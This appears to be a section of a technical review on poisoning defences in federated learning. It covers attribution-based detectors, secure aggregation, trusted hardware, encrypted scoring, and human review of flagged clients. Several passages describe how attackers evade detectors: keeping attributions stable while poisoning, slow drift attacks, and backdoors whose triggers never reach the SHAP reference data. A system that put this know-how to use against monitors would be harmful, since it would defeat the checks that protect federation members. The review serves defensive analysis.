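All four tests become harder if a client tries to influence its own explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe models that behave one way on realistic inputs and another way on the altered copies that SHAP and local linear explanations rely on. In one example, a classifier that depended on race appeared to depend on an unrelated feature. Such a model might also distort the results of a removal test, which also uses altered inputs.

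Singh and colleagues tested an attacker that knew about ZTA-FL's detector. They assumed the attacker could poison its model freely as long as the model's attributions stayed within a fixed distance of those from the previous round. This attacker reduced accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for an attacker without the restriction. The figures are self-reported, and the paper doesn't state the dataset, the share of hostile clients or the permitted distance.

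Singh and colleagues take the result as evidence that the detector limits attackers even when they avoid it. That is reasonable, since the restriction removed about 60% of the damage. But the server would probably flag an unrestricted attacker and discard its update, so the damage that gets past the detector matters more. In the main tests on one dataset, ZTA-FL's accuracy fell by only 4.6 points when 30% of clients flipped labels. If the 12.3% loss occurred with the detector running, an attacker could do more than twice as much damage by keeping its attributions stable. This comparison is rough because the two attacks may also have differed in other ways.

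Slow or coordinated attacks also reduced accuracy. Changes too small to be noticed in any single round lowered it by 7.3% after 50 rounds. Preliminary tests suggested that the server could detect these changes after about 20 rounds by adding up the shifts in SHAP values, but it would mistakenly flag more honest clients. When 40% of clients were hostile, accuracy fell to 78.4%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to attackers shifting the baseline for normal attributions, which they expect to become a problem once more than a quarter of clients collude.

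### Heat maps that change while predictions hold

An attacker may also want to damage the explanations. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied hostile clients that alter the colours of their own training images but keep the correct labels. They assumed these clients could see the shared model, as any participant can, but not the data held by the server or other clients.

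The table shows how Grad-CAM maps from the poisoned shared model compare with maps from a clean one on CIFAR-10. Peak overlap is the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that the two maps have in common.

| Hostile clients | Peak overlap, round 20 | Peak overlap, round 50 | Predictions unchanged, round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.4% | 66.3% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 98.1% |
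| 50% | 50.7% | 35.5% | 98.6% |

When half the clients were hostile, the models agreed on only about a third of the most important pixels. (The overlap fell *to* about 35%, not "by up to 35%" as the paper's abstract says.) The attack had similar effects on photographs of animals and in a fire-detection task.

The last column is the evidence that accuracy held, but its figures measure agreement between predictions, not the share of correct predictions, which was only 70.2% for the clean CIFAR-10 model. Riya and colleagues give two definitions of this agreement. One compares a model's predictions with those of a model trained without attackers, and the other compares a model's predictions for ordinary and recoloured images. Only the first would show directly that poisoning left the model's behaviour intact.

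The clean model's overlap is 100% because it is compared with itself. Two clean models from separate training runs might also highlight different pixels, just as the attention weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's text classifiers varied between runs. Without comparing two such models, nobody can tell how much of the drop at 10% is due to the attack. Chance differences are less likely to explain the larger drops, because on CIFAR-10 the overlap fell steadily with more attackers and more rounds.

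Defences that limit extreme updates helped only partly. In one comparison, the overlap was 41.3% with plain averaging and between 57.7% and 59.0% with three rules that are more robust. Another possible defence is to average several explanation methods, which Baniecki and Biecek describe as effective when an attack targets only one of them. But recolouring images also disturbed integrated gradients, on which ZTA-FL's version of SHAP is partly based, so combining methods might not help much here.

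Riya and colleagues didn't test their attack against a detector that uses heat maps. LayerCAM-AE might flag the hostile clients in the early rounds, while their maps still differ from everyone else's. In later rounds, the honest clients also start from the distorted shared model, so their maps may drift in the same direction. A detector that only compares clients within a round could miss this. Riya and colleagues suggest checking whether explanations for a fixed set of images stay consistent from round to round, which would detect the drift but not identify which clients caused it.

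### Poisoned attribution reports

xFedAlign faces a more direct threat, because its clients report their own attributions. The server combines the reports by taking the median for each input. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* tests hostile clients that know this rule and try to make chosen features look important without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The tests used handwritten digits and eight clients. The next table shows how many of the 128 most important pixels changed.

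| Poisoned clients | Four comparison methods | xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 or 2 pixels | 0 pixels |
| 20% | 49 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 30% | 49 pixels | 27 pixels |
| 40% | 49 pixels | 49 pixels |

xFedAlign's advantage was large at 20% and had disappeared by 40%. The paper plots the results for each level of poisoning, but its summary table gives a single figure for each method, which hides the change. With similar data across clients, an average of 12.2% of the pixels changed with xFedAlign and 23.1% with most of the others. Those figures match the average over all the levels, including one with no attackers at all.

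The median gave no protection at 40%, even though a median can't move beyond the honest clients' values while most clients are honest. It can still move within the range of those values, and because many pixels in an image have similar importance, small movements can change which of them make the top 128. Disagreement between clients, which doesn't depend on a ranking, rose less with xFedAlign than with the other methods even at 40% (by 0.0087, compared with 0.0113 or more).

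A federation with eight clients can't have exactly 10% or 40% of them hostile, so the percentages are approximate. The result still matters for any detector that bases its standard for a normal explanation on clients' reports. Hostile clients could shift that standard, and the server might then flag an honest client for not matching it.

### Does effective poisoning have to shift attributions?

Singh and colleagues argue that an attacker can't poison a model effectively without changing which features it relies on. If they are right, a server that monitors attributions will always have some evidence of an attack. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes that

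$$\lVert \phi_j - \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert \ge \rho\,\alpha$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attacker's list of SHAP values, $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference list, $\alpha$ is the size of the attacker's change to the model, and $\rho$ is the minimum sensitivity of the SHAP values to such changes. Assuming that $\rho$ is greater than zero means assuming that every attack shifts the attributions. Under the theorem, the server will probably flag attacks above a certain size, and that size grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero.

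The claim holds in practice only if the reference data include inputs on which the attack changes the model's behaviour. The explanation method must register that change, and the shift must be larger than the ordinary differences between honest clients. The reference list must also be free of the attacker's influence.

A backdoor can fail the first condition. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) gives the example of a model that classifies blue cars as planes if they carry a certain logo. The attacker wants the model to classify blue cars without the logo correctly, so that clean validation data can't expose the backdoor.

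In the disease example, the honest model had SHAP attributions of 0.5 for feature A and 0.3 for feature B. Suppose a poisoned model behaves identically unless a third feature, T, is present, in which case its output drops to 0.2. If T is absent from both the reference sample and the background data, SHAP never evaluates the model with T present. Every output it uses is the same as the honest model's, so the attributions are still 0.5 and 0.3, with 0 for T. The client gets a perfect stability score of 1, even though its backdoor works whenever T is present. Here $\rho$ is zero and the theorem offers no protection.

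A weaker version of the claim is true for exact Shapley values, which add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for the background. For a patient with A, B and T, the honest model's output is 0.9 and the background output is 0.1, so the attributions add up to 0.8. The poisoned model's output is 0.2, so its attributions add up to 0.1, and at least some of them must have changed. The server could detect the change if it had a reference sample containing the trigger and it explained the same class for both models.

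The values in a Grad-CAM heat map don't have to sum to any particular total, so even a triggered image's heat map may not reveal the attack. Baniecki and Biecek describe "fully disguising" backdoors, tested outside federated learning, in which the trigger changes the prediction but the explanation still looks like the original.

In real networks, unlike in this example, training a model to recognise a trigger usually changes parameters that also affect ordinary inputs, so the attributions may shift slightly. RAB²-DEF excluded most backdoored clients on CIFAR-10 without using any triggered images, though possibly only because those clients had enlarged their updates. In the ZTA-FL tests, backdoors succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 87.3% under plain averaging. The rate rose to 18.4% for "clean-label" backdoors, in which the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels. Attributions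 can thus provide evidence of a backdoor, but normal attributions don't show that a client is honest.

A server could estimate how many backdoors it would miss by planting some in simulated clients and running its detector on reference data without the triggers. It could check whether each backdoor worked by using the trigger. Ozdayi and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy this way, on a separate set of images to which they had added the pattern. With a real attacker, the server doesn't have the pattern to add.

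## What privacy protection lets the server explain

Nearly all the detectors and tests described so far need each client's update or model. Many federations hide these from the server, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard whose model has a separate parameter for each word. Training changes that parameter only if the user has typed the word, so the server could list a user's recent words by checking which entries of the update are nonzero.

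### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. Suppose two clients have updates of 3 and 4. They agree on a secret random number, 5, called a mask. The first client adds the mask and sends 8, and the second subtracts it and sends −1. The server adds the two messages and gets 7, which is the correct total because the mask cancels. It can't tell whether the updates were 3 and 4, 10 and −3, or any other pair with the same sum.

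In a larger federation, every pair of clients shares a mask for each entry of the update. The clients let values wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that every masked value is equally likely. Without wrapping, an unusually large masked value could be a sign of a large update.

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If the second client disappears after the first has sent 8, nothing cancels the mask. Clients therefore split the secrets behind their masks into shares and distribute them, so that the server can reconstruct a missing mask if enough of the remaining clients help. But a dishonest server could then pretend that the first client had dropped out, obtain its mask and recover the 3. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own, and honest clients never give the server shares of both masks for the same client.

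With 1,024 clients and about a million entries per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. In the original protocol, the server's total communication grows with the square of the number of clients. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each client shares masks with only some of the others, so the total grows only slightly faster than the number of clients.

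The server can't run Krum, an autoencoder or SHERPA on a total of 7, so it can't use them to flag a client or explain a flag. If the second client sent a poisoned update of 1,000 instead of 4, the server would see only the total, 1,003. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that hiding individual updates lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters. The server can still test the combined model and might find that it labels striped cars as birds, but it can't tell which client caused the error.

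### Scoring inside trusted hardware

One solution is to run the detector in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor designed so that even the server's operator can't read its contents. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes how this works with Intel's SGX enclaves. The enclave produces a report containing a fingerprint of the code it is running, signed with a key that the manufacturer endorses. A client checks the report, then sends its update to the enclave over an encrypted channel.

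The code in the enclave works with unmasked updates, so it could run any of the detectors in this report and compute the same explanations. It could also support detectors that depend on earlier rounds, such as FedLAW, because an enclave can encrypt its records and store them outside. The main drawback is that clients have to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's isolation.

However, a detailed explanation can undo the protection. If the enclave reported that a keyboard user's score came mostly from the parameter for one word, the operator would learn that the user had typed that word. Naming only the layer would reveal less. Clients can check the enclave's code before they send anything, so they can find out how detailed the released explanations will be.

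### Computing scores on encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This is enough to compute the distances in Krum, but sorting them requires comparisons, which are very slow on encrypted numbers.

*Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the decryption key to a separate, trusted key centre. The server computes the encrypted distances between clients' models and sends them to the centre, which decrypts and sorts them. The centre returns an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks which clients to keep. The server uses this list to combine the encrypted models without learning which clients it has excluded.

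The key centre could therefore explain a flag, but the server couldn't. The centre receives only the total distance between the client's model and each neighbour, so it can break down the Krum score by neighbour but not by parameter. If the server computed a separate distance for each layer, the centre could also name the layer that contributed most.

With ten clients and a network of 21 million parameters, the computation took 30 seconds per epoch (one pass of training) without encryption, about nine minutes with Lancelot, and more than three hours with a standard encryption library. With 50 clients and Multi-Krum, it took 41 seconds without encryption and almost four hours with Lancelot.

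The privacy protection also has two gaps. If the server passed the encrypted models to the key centre, the centre could decrypt them all. Krum also keeps only one client's model, so the centre decrypts that model and sends it to everyone as the combined model, although the recipients don't learn whose it is. Multi-Krum avoids this by averaging several clients' models.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the key centre with two or more servers that can decrypt only by cooperating, so the updates stay private unless all the servers collude. The clients multiply their encrypted updates by a shared secret number, $r$, and the servers decrypt only statistics computed from the results. In Krum, this multiplies every squared distance by $r^2$. If $r$ were 3, the scores of 0.02 and 14.6 in the earlier five-client example would become 0.18 and 131.4. The servers could still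 choose the right update and correctly report that one score was 730 times the other, but they wouldn't know the actual distances.

Kasyap and colleagues' system supports Krum, cosine similarity and several other rules. They report that it runs up to 10 times faster than ELSA and up to 100 times faster than Prio, two earlier systems that also divide trust between servers. SHAP would be much harder to add, because the servers would have to run each client's encrypted network on many altered inputs.

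### Checking groups of clients

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) keeps secure aggregation but applies it to small, overlapping groups. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. The server sees each group's combined model and tests it on reference data. If the first group fails and the second passes, the server clears clients 2, 3 and 5 and still suspects clients 1 and 4. It would need to test another group to tell those two apart.

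The explanation for a flag is then a list of failed group tests. The server can report how badly each group's model performed, and on which class, but not what was unusual about the client's own update.

In the experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, so the average client belonged to about two groups. The server tested the groups in only one round, which required about twice the communication of ordinary secure aggregation. The loss of privacy was greater, with each client hidden among four clients instead of 15, since no combination of the group totals isolates fewer than four.

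When five clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, the shared model classified 38.4% of horses as deer without a defence and 5.3% with one version of FedGT. The same version did less well on skin-lesion images, where the clients' data were uneven and five attackers relabelled melanomas as moles. It reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but it also lowered balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute such losses to removing too many honest clients.

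These results also show how weak the evidence for a flag can be. The method assumes that 5% of group tests give the wrong answer, but on the skin-lesion data 19.5% did. A hospital could be removed from the federation because of two failed tests, each of which might reflect another hospital's unusual patients.

### Adding noise and sending summaries

Differential privacy limits how much any one client or record can affect what an observer sees. The usual method is to clip each contribution to a maximum size and then add random noise. A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection and more noise.

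If the server adds noise only to the combined model, it can still compute scores and explanations from the original updates. But this doesn't protect clients from the server. For that, they have to add noise before they send anything. If each client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all $d$ entries of its update, the squared distance between two updates grows by an average of

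$$2d\sigma^2$$

The table shows how this changes two clients' squared distances from a third client. Each update has a million entries and a length of at most 1 before noise is added.

| Noise per entry ($\sigma$) | Ordinary client | Unusual client | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 5 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | about 2,000,000 | about 2,000,000 | about 2,800 |

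With the smaller amount of noise, the server can still easily tell which client is unusual, but it can't reliably say which parameters made the update unusual. A typical entry in an update of this length is about 0.001, the same size as the noise. The server could still compare large layers, because random variation matters less in a sum over many parameters.

With the larger amount of noise, random variation of about 2,800 hides the original difference of 2, and the score becomes useless. A strong privacy guarantee against the server usually requires at least this much noise per entry. Jiang and colleagues also note that differential privacy often needs so much noise that the shared model becomes inaccurate.

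Clients can reduce the problem by sending short summaries, which have fewer entries to protect. In xFedAlign, the system from *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, clients send shortened lists of attributions after clipping and rounding the values and adding light noise. These lists add a few kilobytes per round to the usual updates.

A detector could compare such summaries and tell a client for which classes its attributions were unusual, but it would miss anything the summaries leave out. xFedAlign's design also conflicts with secure aggregation, which clients are supposed to use to send the summaries. Secure aggregation gives the server only a sum, and the server can't calculate the median it needs from that. It would need either the individual summaries or a more elaborate protocol.

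### What explanations reveal about training data

Explanations can leak private data even when the updates are well protected. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 57 studies of privacy and explanations. They describe attacks that use explanations to infer sensitive attributes, copy a model or reconstruct its training data. In membership inference, another type of attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

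In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) tested membership inference on shared SHAP values. They trained fraud detectors on 8,000 card transactions, either held in one place or split evenly among three simulated clients, and computed SHAP values for 40 features of each transaction. The attacker was another model, trained on SHAP values labeled by whether the transaction was in the detector's training data. It then classified 1,200 examples it hadn't been trained on, half of them from the detector's training data, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

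| Fraud detector | Attacker's accuracy | Ten most important features unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in one place | 61.67% | 100% |
| Federated | 51.58% | 100% |
| Federated, noise added to SHAP values | 49.75% | 80% |
| Federated, noise added to the model | 49.92% | 70% |

The first result is clear evidence of a leak, but the second isn't, because guessing on 1,200 examples would often produce an accuracy between 47% and 53%. The difference could easily be chance, although Gul and Homayounvala interpret the 51.58% as remaining leakage that their noise removes. The experiment also doesn't show that federated training prevents leaks, since they tuned the centralised model separately.

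With the noise added, two of the ten most important features changed, and the rank correlation with the original SHAP values was 0.793. Adding noise to the model itself was far worse and left the fraud detector no better than guessing. The formal protection is also probably weaker than the stated privacy budget of 1.2. The study used Laplace noise, which has to match the largest possible change in the sum of the absolute SHAP values, but scaled it to a limit of 0.8 on the vector's length. With 40 features, that limit still allows the sum to reach about 5.1.

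This setting differs from one in which a server explains client updates. Gul and Homayounvala explained predictions about individual transactions, many of them from the training data, and gave the attacker thousands of examples. A server that explains a flag describes a client's model, usually with the server's own reference data, and may release only one explanation per flag. The 61.67% therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of explaining flags.

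The more obvious risk is that a flag reveals something about the client as a whole. If the server tells the federation that a hospital's score came mostly from the output for a rare disease, the other members can guess that the hospital treats it. The server may therefore need to give the flagged client a different explanation from the one it gives everyone else.

### Proving that the server ran the detector

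A client that receives an explanation normally has to trust that the server ran the detector. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a two-stage detector. The server first uses cosine similarity to compare each client's model with that client's previous model and the last shared model. If any similarity is too low, the server measures every model's distance from the last shared model and, as in LayerCAM-AE, removes clients whose distance is more than a set number of standard deviations, $\lambda$, above the mean. In the tests, the server took 33 to 100 seconds to produce a proof, depending on the network, and a client could check it in 3 milliseconds. To keep proof generation manageable, the detector examines only the second-to-last layer of each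 model, so a valid proof provides no assurance about the other layers.

The server still sees every client's model, but the proof hides the scores and the cut-off from clients. A flagged client can therefore confirm that the server followed the procedure without learning how far its model was from the cut-off. The server could explain the flag by disclosing the client's distance and the cut-off, and proving that both are correct.

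A proof also has to cover the right inputs, because a dishonest server could run the detector correctly on a false version of a client's model. Clients could prevent this by publishing fingerprints of their models for the proof to include, but Han and colleagues don't describe such a step. Kasyap and colleagues' system also lets clients verify that the servers applied the robust rule, provided at least one server is honest, and it keeps the updates private.

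Even a perfect proof that the server followed the rule doesn't show that the rule was right. Han and colleagues call a model's distance its "evilness level", although an honest specialist hospital could also have a large distance. They found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best when 40% of clients were attackers, and used it as the default in later tests. If the distances of honest clients followed a normal distribution, this setting would remove about 31% of them whenever the second stage ran in a round without attackers, and each removed client could still receive a valid proof that the server had followed the rule.

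## Human review of flagged clients

A human reviewer can restore an honest hospital that a detector has wrongly excluded, but needs evidence beyond the anomaly score.

### What a reviewer can decide

A reviewer has five main options, which call for different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the client | Its update helps the shared model, and something harmless explains why it is unusual | The update contains a backdoor that the tests missed |
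| Reduce its weight | The evidence is mixed, and a smaller contribution would do little harm | An honest specialist permanently loses influence |
| Exclude it | Its update damages the shared model in tests | The federation loses data that nobody else has |
| Investigate | Tests disagree, or the result changes with the reference data | The delay costs an honest client several rounds |
| Contact the client | There is a specific question that its records could answer | The question warns an attacker |

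Some of the best evidence comes from testing the model with and without the flagged update. The server combines the round's updates both ways and tests the two resulting models on reference data. If a specialist hospital's update improves accuracy on a rare disease and changes little else, the reviewer has a good reason to restore it. Because this test could miss a backdoor, the reviewer should also look for a harmless explanation for the flag, such as the hospital's mix of patients.

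Reducing a client's weight is a compromise, but an attacker can offset the reduction by sending a longer update. Reducing weights can also be unfair to honest clients. *MoFed-Guard* (Khan, Zeb and colleagues, 2026) weights roadside units that jointly train a model to recognise false safety messages from vehicles. The paper warns that such weighting may systematically penalise legitimate clients with small datasets or rare classes, and argues that developers should audit for this.

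A reviewer can exclude an update that damages the model without proving that the client intended harm. Intent matters more for a permanent ban, but Khan and colleagues note that SHAP values can't establish it. Zhang's *FedCare* describes a visual tool that assesses whether a failure is malicious and recommends a defence. A reviewer could use the tool's assessment to decide what to check first, but not as a substitute for checking.

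Keeping a suspicious client during an investigation can also endanger other clients' privacy. Sandeepa and colleagues showed this with a model that classified faces as male or female. Three of ten clients labelled everyone with black hair as male and watched for honest clients to correct the error. An attack model used these corrections to infer, with 85.2% accuracy, whether honest clients' training data included people with black hair. When the server removed the three attackers, accuracy fell to 31.6%, and the published scores match those of an attack model that always gives the same answer.

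### How many flags are correct

Before judging an individual flag, a reviewer should know how often flags are correct. SHERPA, which compares Shapley attributions of client models, caught 98% of attackers on the NSL-KDD network traffic dataset and wrongly flagged 24.4% of honest clients. In a federation of 1,000 clients with 50 attackers, these rates would give

$$\frac{0.98 \times 50}{0.98 \times 50 + 0.244 \times 950} = \frac{49}{49 + 231.8} \approx 17\%$$

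About five in six flagged clients would be honest, even though the detector misses only one attacker. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common attackers are:

| Attackers among 1,000 clients | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 122 | 80% |
| 200 | 196 | 195 | 50% |
| 50 | 49 | 232 | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 242 | 4% |

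Sandeepa and colleagues measured these rates with 20 clients, half of them malicious, so the rates may not hold when attackers are rare. One reason is that SHERPA's threshold is the average number of suspicion points in the round. If attackers have 10 points each and honest clients have 1 on average, the threshold is 5.5 when half the clients are attackers and 1.45 when 5% are. An honest client with 2 points would be excluded only in the second case. But the clusters may be cleaner with fewer attackers, which would give honest clients fewer points.

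The 17% figure means that there are 4.7 honest clients for every attacker among the flagged clients. Without further evidence, excluding every flagged client makes sense only if keeping an attacker does more than 4.7 times as much harm as losing an honest client. In Malkani's heart-disease federation, accuracy fell by at least 15 points without the largest hospital, so an attack would have to be very damaging to justify excluding that hospital on a flag alone.

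Waiting for a second flag might help. If errors were independent from round to round, about 48 attackers and 57 honest clients would be flagged twice in a row, so 46% of those flags would be correct. After three flags in a row, 77% would be correct. But errors about a specialist hospital aren't independent, because its patients are unusual in every round. Requiring repeated flags therefore removes accidental errors and leaves the reviewer with attackers and consistently unusual honest clients, which are the hardest to tell apart.

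### Ten hospitals and a million phones

With the same error rates, a federation of ten hospitals with one attacker would produce about three flags per round. Many would concern the same hospitals, so staff could open one case per hospital instead of reviewing every flag. They could ask the data manager whether the hospital had changed its scanner, diagnosis codes or training settings. The hospital could check its own records without sending them to the server.

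Even this review takes longer than a training round. By the time a reviewer clears a hospital, the shared model has changed and the excluded update is out of date, so restoring the hospital usually means letting it train again from the current model. If the federation can tolerate the delay, it can instead pause training until the reviewer decides.

With a million phones, 5% of them attackers, the server would flag about 281,000 if every phone took part once. At five minutes per flag, the review would take 23,400 hours, or roughly 13 years of full-time work for one person. Phone owners also probably couldn't explain an unusual update, and secure aggregation may prevent the server from examining it.

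In such a federation, the server has to handle individual flags automatically, but people can review the flagging rule. If they could determine whether each flag in a random sample of 400 was correct, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about four percentage points. Sampling unflagged phones would be much less useful because, with SHERPA's rates, only about one in 700 would be an attacker, and a sample of 400 would more likely than not contain none. The operators could better estimate how many attackers the detector misses by planting simulated ones.

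If a keyboard model's detector often flagged people who type in a minority language, the model could become worse for all of them, even though no single exclusion looked important. Reviewers could look for this by comparing flag rates between groups, much as Khan and colleagues propose for small and unusual clients. They would need some information about group membership, which phones could report in aggregate.

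### Inspecting a client with VADAF

Reviewers need a way to examine the clients they do investigate. Meng, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *VADAF*, describe a visual tool with four linked views:

- The main view shows accuracy and loss over the whole training run, then the individual clients in selected rounds.
- The projection view places the shared model at the centre of a map and the clients around it, with more unusual models generally further away.
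- The client view shows one client's history, including how much data it used.
- The model view shows how the client's parameters differ from the shared model's and which classes its model confuses.

The main view also groups clients by how many rounds they have joined. This helps a reviewer recognise newcomers, whose models may be unusual only because they have had little training.

VADAF flags a client if its model's distance from the new shared model is more than three scaled median absolute deviations above the median distance. If honest clients' distances followed the half-normal distribution that Meng and colleagues assume, the rule would flag nearly 9% of those clients, though the researchers call the threshold conservative. In their tests on handwritten digits, 100 clients took part in each round, so a reviewer could expect about nine wrong flags per round.

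One case study by Meng and colleagues shows why a reviewer may need to contact a client. In a training run without attackers, the tool flagged a client whose model stayed inaccurate after many rounds, and several other clients showed similar patterns. The tool helped the researchers see that these clients' models performed better than malicious ones, but they found the explanation by examining the original training data, which contained slanted or incomplete digits. In a real federation, only the client could examine that data. *HetVis* (2022) presents a visual approach to identifying such differences between clients' data.

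In a second case study, some clients reversed the signs of their updates or added noise after training. Their accuracy and loss looked normal because they had trained honestly, but the distance rule flagged every client that reversed its signs or added large amounts of noise. It missed small amounts of noise, which did little damage. In a third case study, which used CIFAR-10 photographs, the rule failed to flag clients that had relabelled a single class, so a reviewer who examined only flagged clients would have missed them.

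Meng and colleagues evaluated the tool by interviewing a machine-learning professor and two PhD students while they used it. All three found it useful, but one warned that the client view is unsuitable for real federations because of their privacy requirements. The interviews don't show whether the tool improved the experts' decisions, because Meng and colleagues don't report how many clients the experts judged correctly or how they would have done without it.

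### Tracing a wrong prediction back to clients

With VADAF, a reviewer starts with an unusual client. A reviewer can also start with a mistake by the shared model and look for the client that contributed most to it. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) presents a method for this based on how federated averaging combines the clients' models.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In the shared model, those weights are averages of the clients' weights, so the server can split the sum into one part per client. For example, three hospitals with equal amounts of data have the weights below for a unit whose inputs are 1 and 2:

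| Hospital | Weights | Contribution to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 |
| B | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3 |
| C | (0.3, 0) | (0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, which is exactly what the shared model computes with its averaged weights of (0.5, 0.2). TraceFL then multiplies each contribution by the unit's gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction reacts to that unit. Client $k$'s total is

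$$T_k = \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j\, p_k\, (w_{k,j} \cdot z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ holds the inputs to unit $j$, $w_{k,j}$ holds client $k$'s weights for that unit, $p_k$ is the client's share of the data and $c_j$ is the gradient. The factor $\beta_j$ gives later layers more importance. TraceFL applies a softmax to the totals and identifies the client with the highest score as the most responsible.

To test TraceFL on wrong predictions, Gill and colleagues changed one label in the training data of one client out of ten. In the medical version, a hospital labelled a type of cancer-associated tissue as fat. Averaged over 18 combinations of datasets and data distributions, TraceFL identified the faulty client 99.3% of the time. FedDebug, an earlier tool that compares how clients' models react to an input, identified the client 32% of the time on the image datasets. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds on average,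 so a reviewer could use it on individual mistakes.

TraceFL's evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on whether a client is unusual. A reviewer has a stronger case for excluding a flagged hospital if TraceFL repeatedly traces wrong diagnoses to it, and a reason to restore it if TraceFL traces correct diagnoses of a rare disease to it.

TraceFL can't trace anything to an update that the server has excluded, because that update isn't part of the shared model. The server would have to build a trial model that includes it. TraceFL also divides responsibility only among the clients in the latest round. If an attacker poisoned the model in an earlier round and then left, honest clients start from the poisoned model, and TraceFL may attribute a resulting mistake to one of them.

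Gill and colleagues define "responsible" clients narrowly, as those that trained on data with the predicted label. If the shared model mistakes cancer-associated tissue for fat, a hospital with many correctly labelled images of fat might also rank highly. The tests had only one faulty client at a time, so they don't show how well TraceFL distinguishes several attackers from such hospitals.

A client's dataset size can also distort the ranking. Every client starts from the same parameters, and the formula multiplies the contribution of those shared parameters by the client's share of the data. A large hospital could therefore rank first partly because of parameters it received from the server. The published pseudocode omits the multiplication by data share, so it is unclear whether the tests had this problem.

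The method works only for classification. It also needs each client's weights, so ordinary secure aggregation would prevent the server from using it. It kept its accuracy when Gill and colleagues added small amounts of noise for differential privacy.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes correct flags easier to uphold and wrong flags easier to reject. These two effects need to be measured separately. Among the 281 flags in the 1,000-client example, a reviewer who upheld 90% of all flags would exclude 44 attackers and 209 honest clients. Only 17% of the exclusions would be correct, the same share as among the original flags. If an explanation led the reviewer to uphold only 30% of the wrong flags, while still upholding 90% of the correct ones, the number of excluded honest clients would fall to 70 and 39% of the exclusions would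 be correct.

Controlled studies outside federated learning suggest this improvement isn't automatic. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Their participants solved mazes with advice that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze unaided.

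Neither study tested security analysts or people who run federations, so the effects may differ in size for them. Still, the second result suggests that an explanation for a flag may be more useful if the reviewer can check it. A heat map is hard to check, but a reviewer can test a claim like "Your model calls most handwritten ones sevens" by running the model on a few images.

Developers of federated defences have mostly not tested this. RAB²-DEF, a defence by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, compares local linear explanations across clients. They describe these explanations as oriented towards model validation rather than human values, but suggest that they could help a client understand why it was excluded.

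A fairly simple direct test would be to simulate attackers and honest specialists, show reviewers the resulting flags with and without explanations, and count correct decisions for each group. Some reviewers should receive convincing explanations that are deliberately unfaithful. If these reviewers upheld as many flags as the others, the explanations would be persuading reviewers without informing them.

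### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in areas such as employment and education. Under the version adopted in 2024, they also include many AI-based medical devices. Two of the Act's articles are relevant to flagged clients.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements concern the finished system, such as a diagnostic model in a hospital, and don't clearly require a human to review each update that a server excludes during training.

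Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. In the Act, "model poisoning" means manipulating pre-trained components, while researchers in federated learning use the term for manipulating updates. The article's broader cybersecurity duties may cover updates, which are neither training data nor quite pre-trained components. A provider could use a detector such as SHERPA as one measure, but the Act doesn't prescribe any particular detector or explanation.

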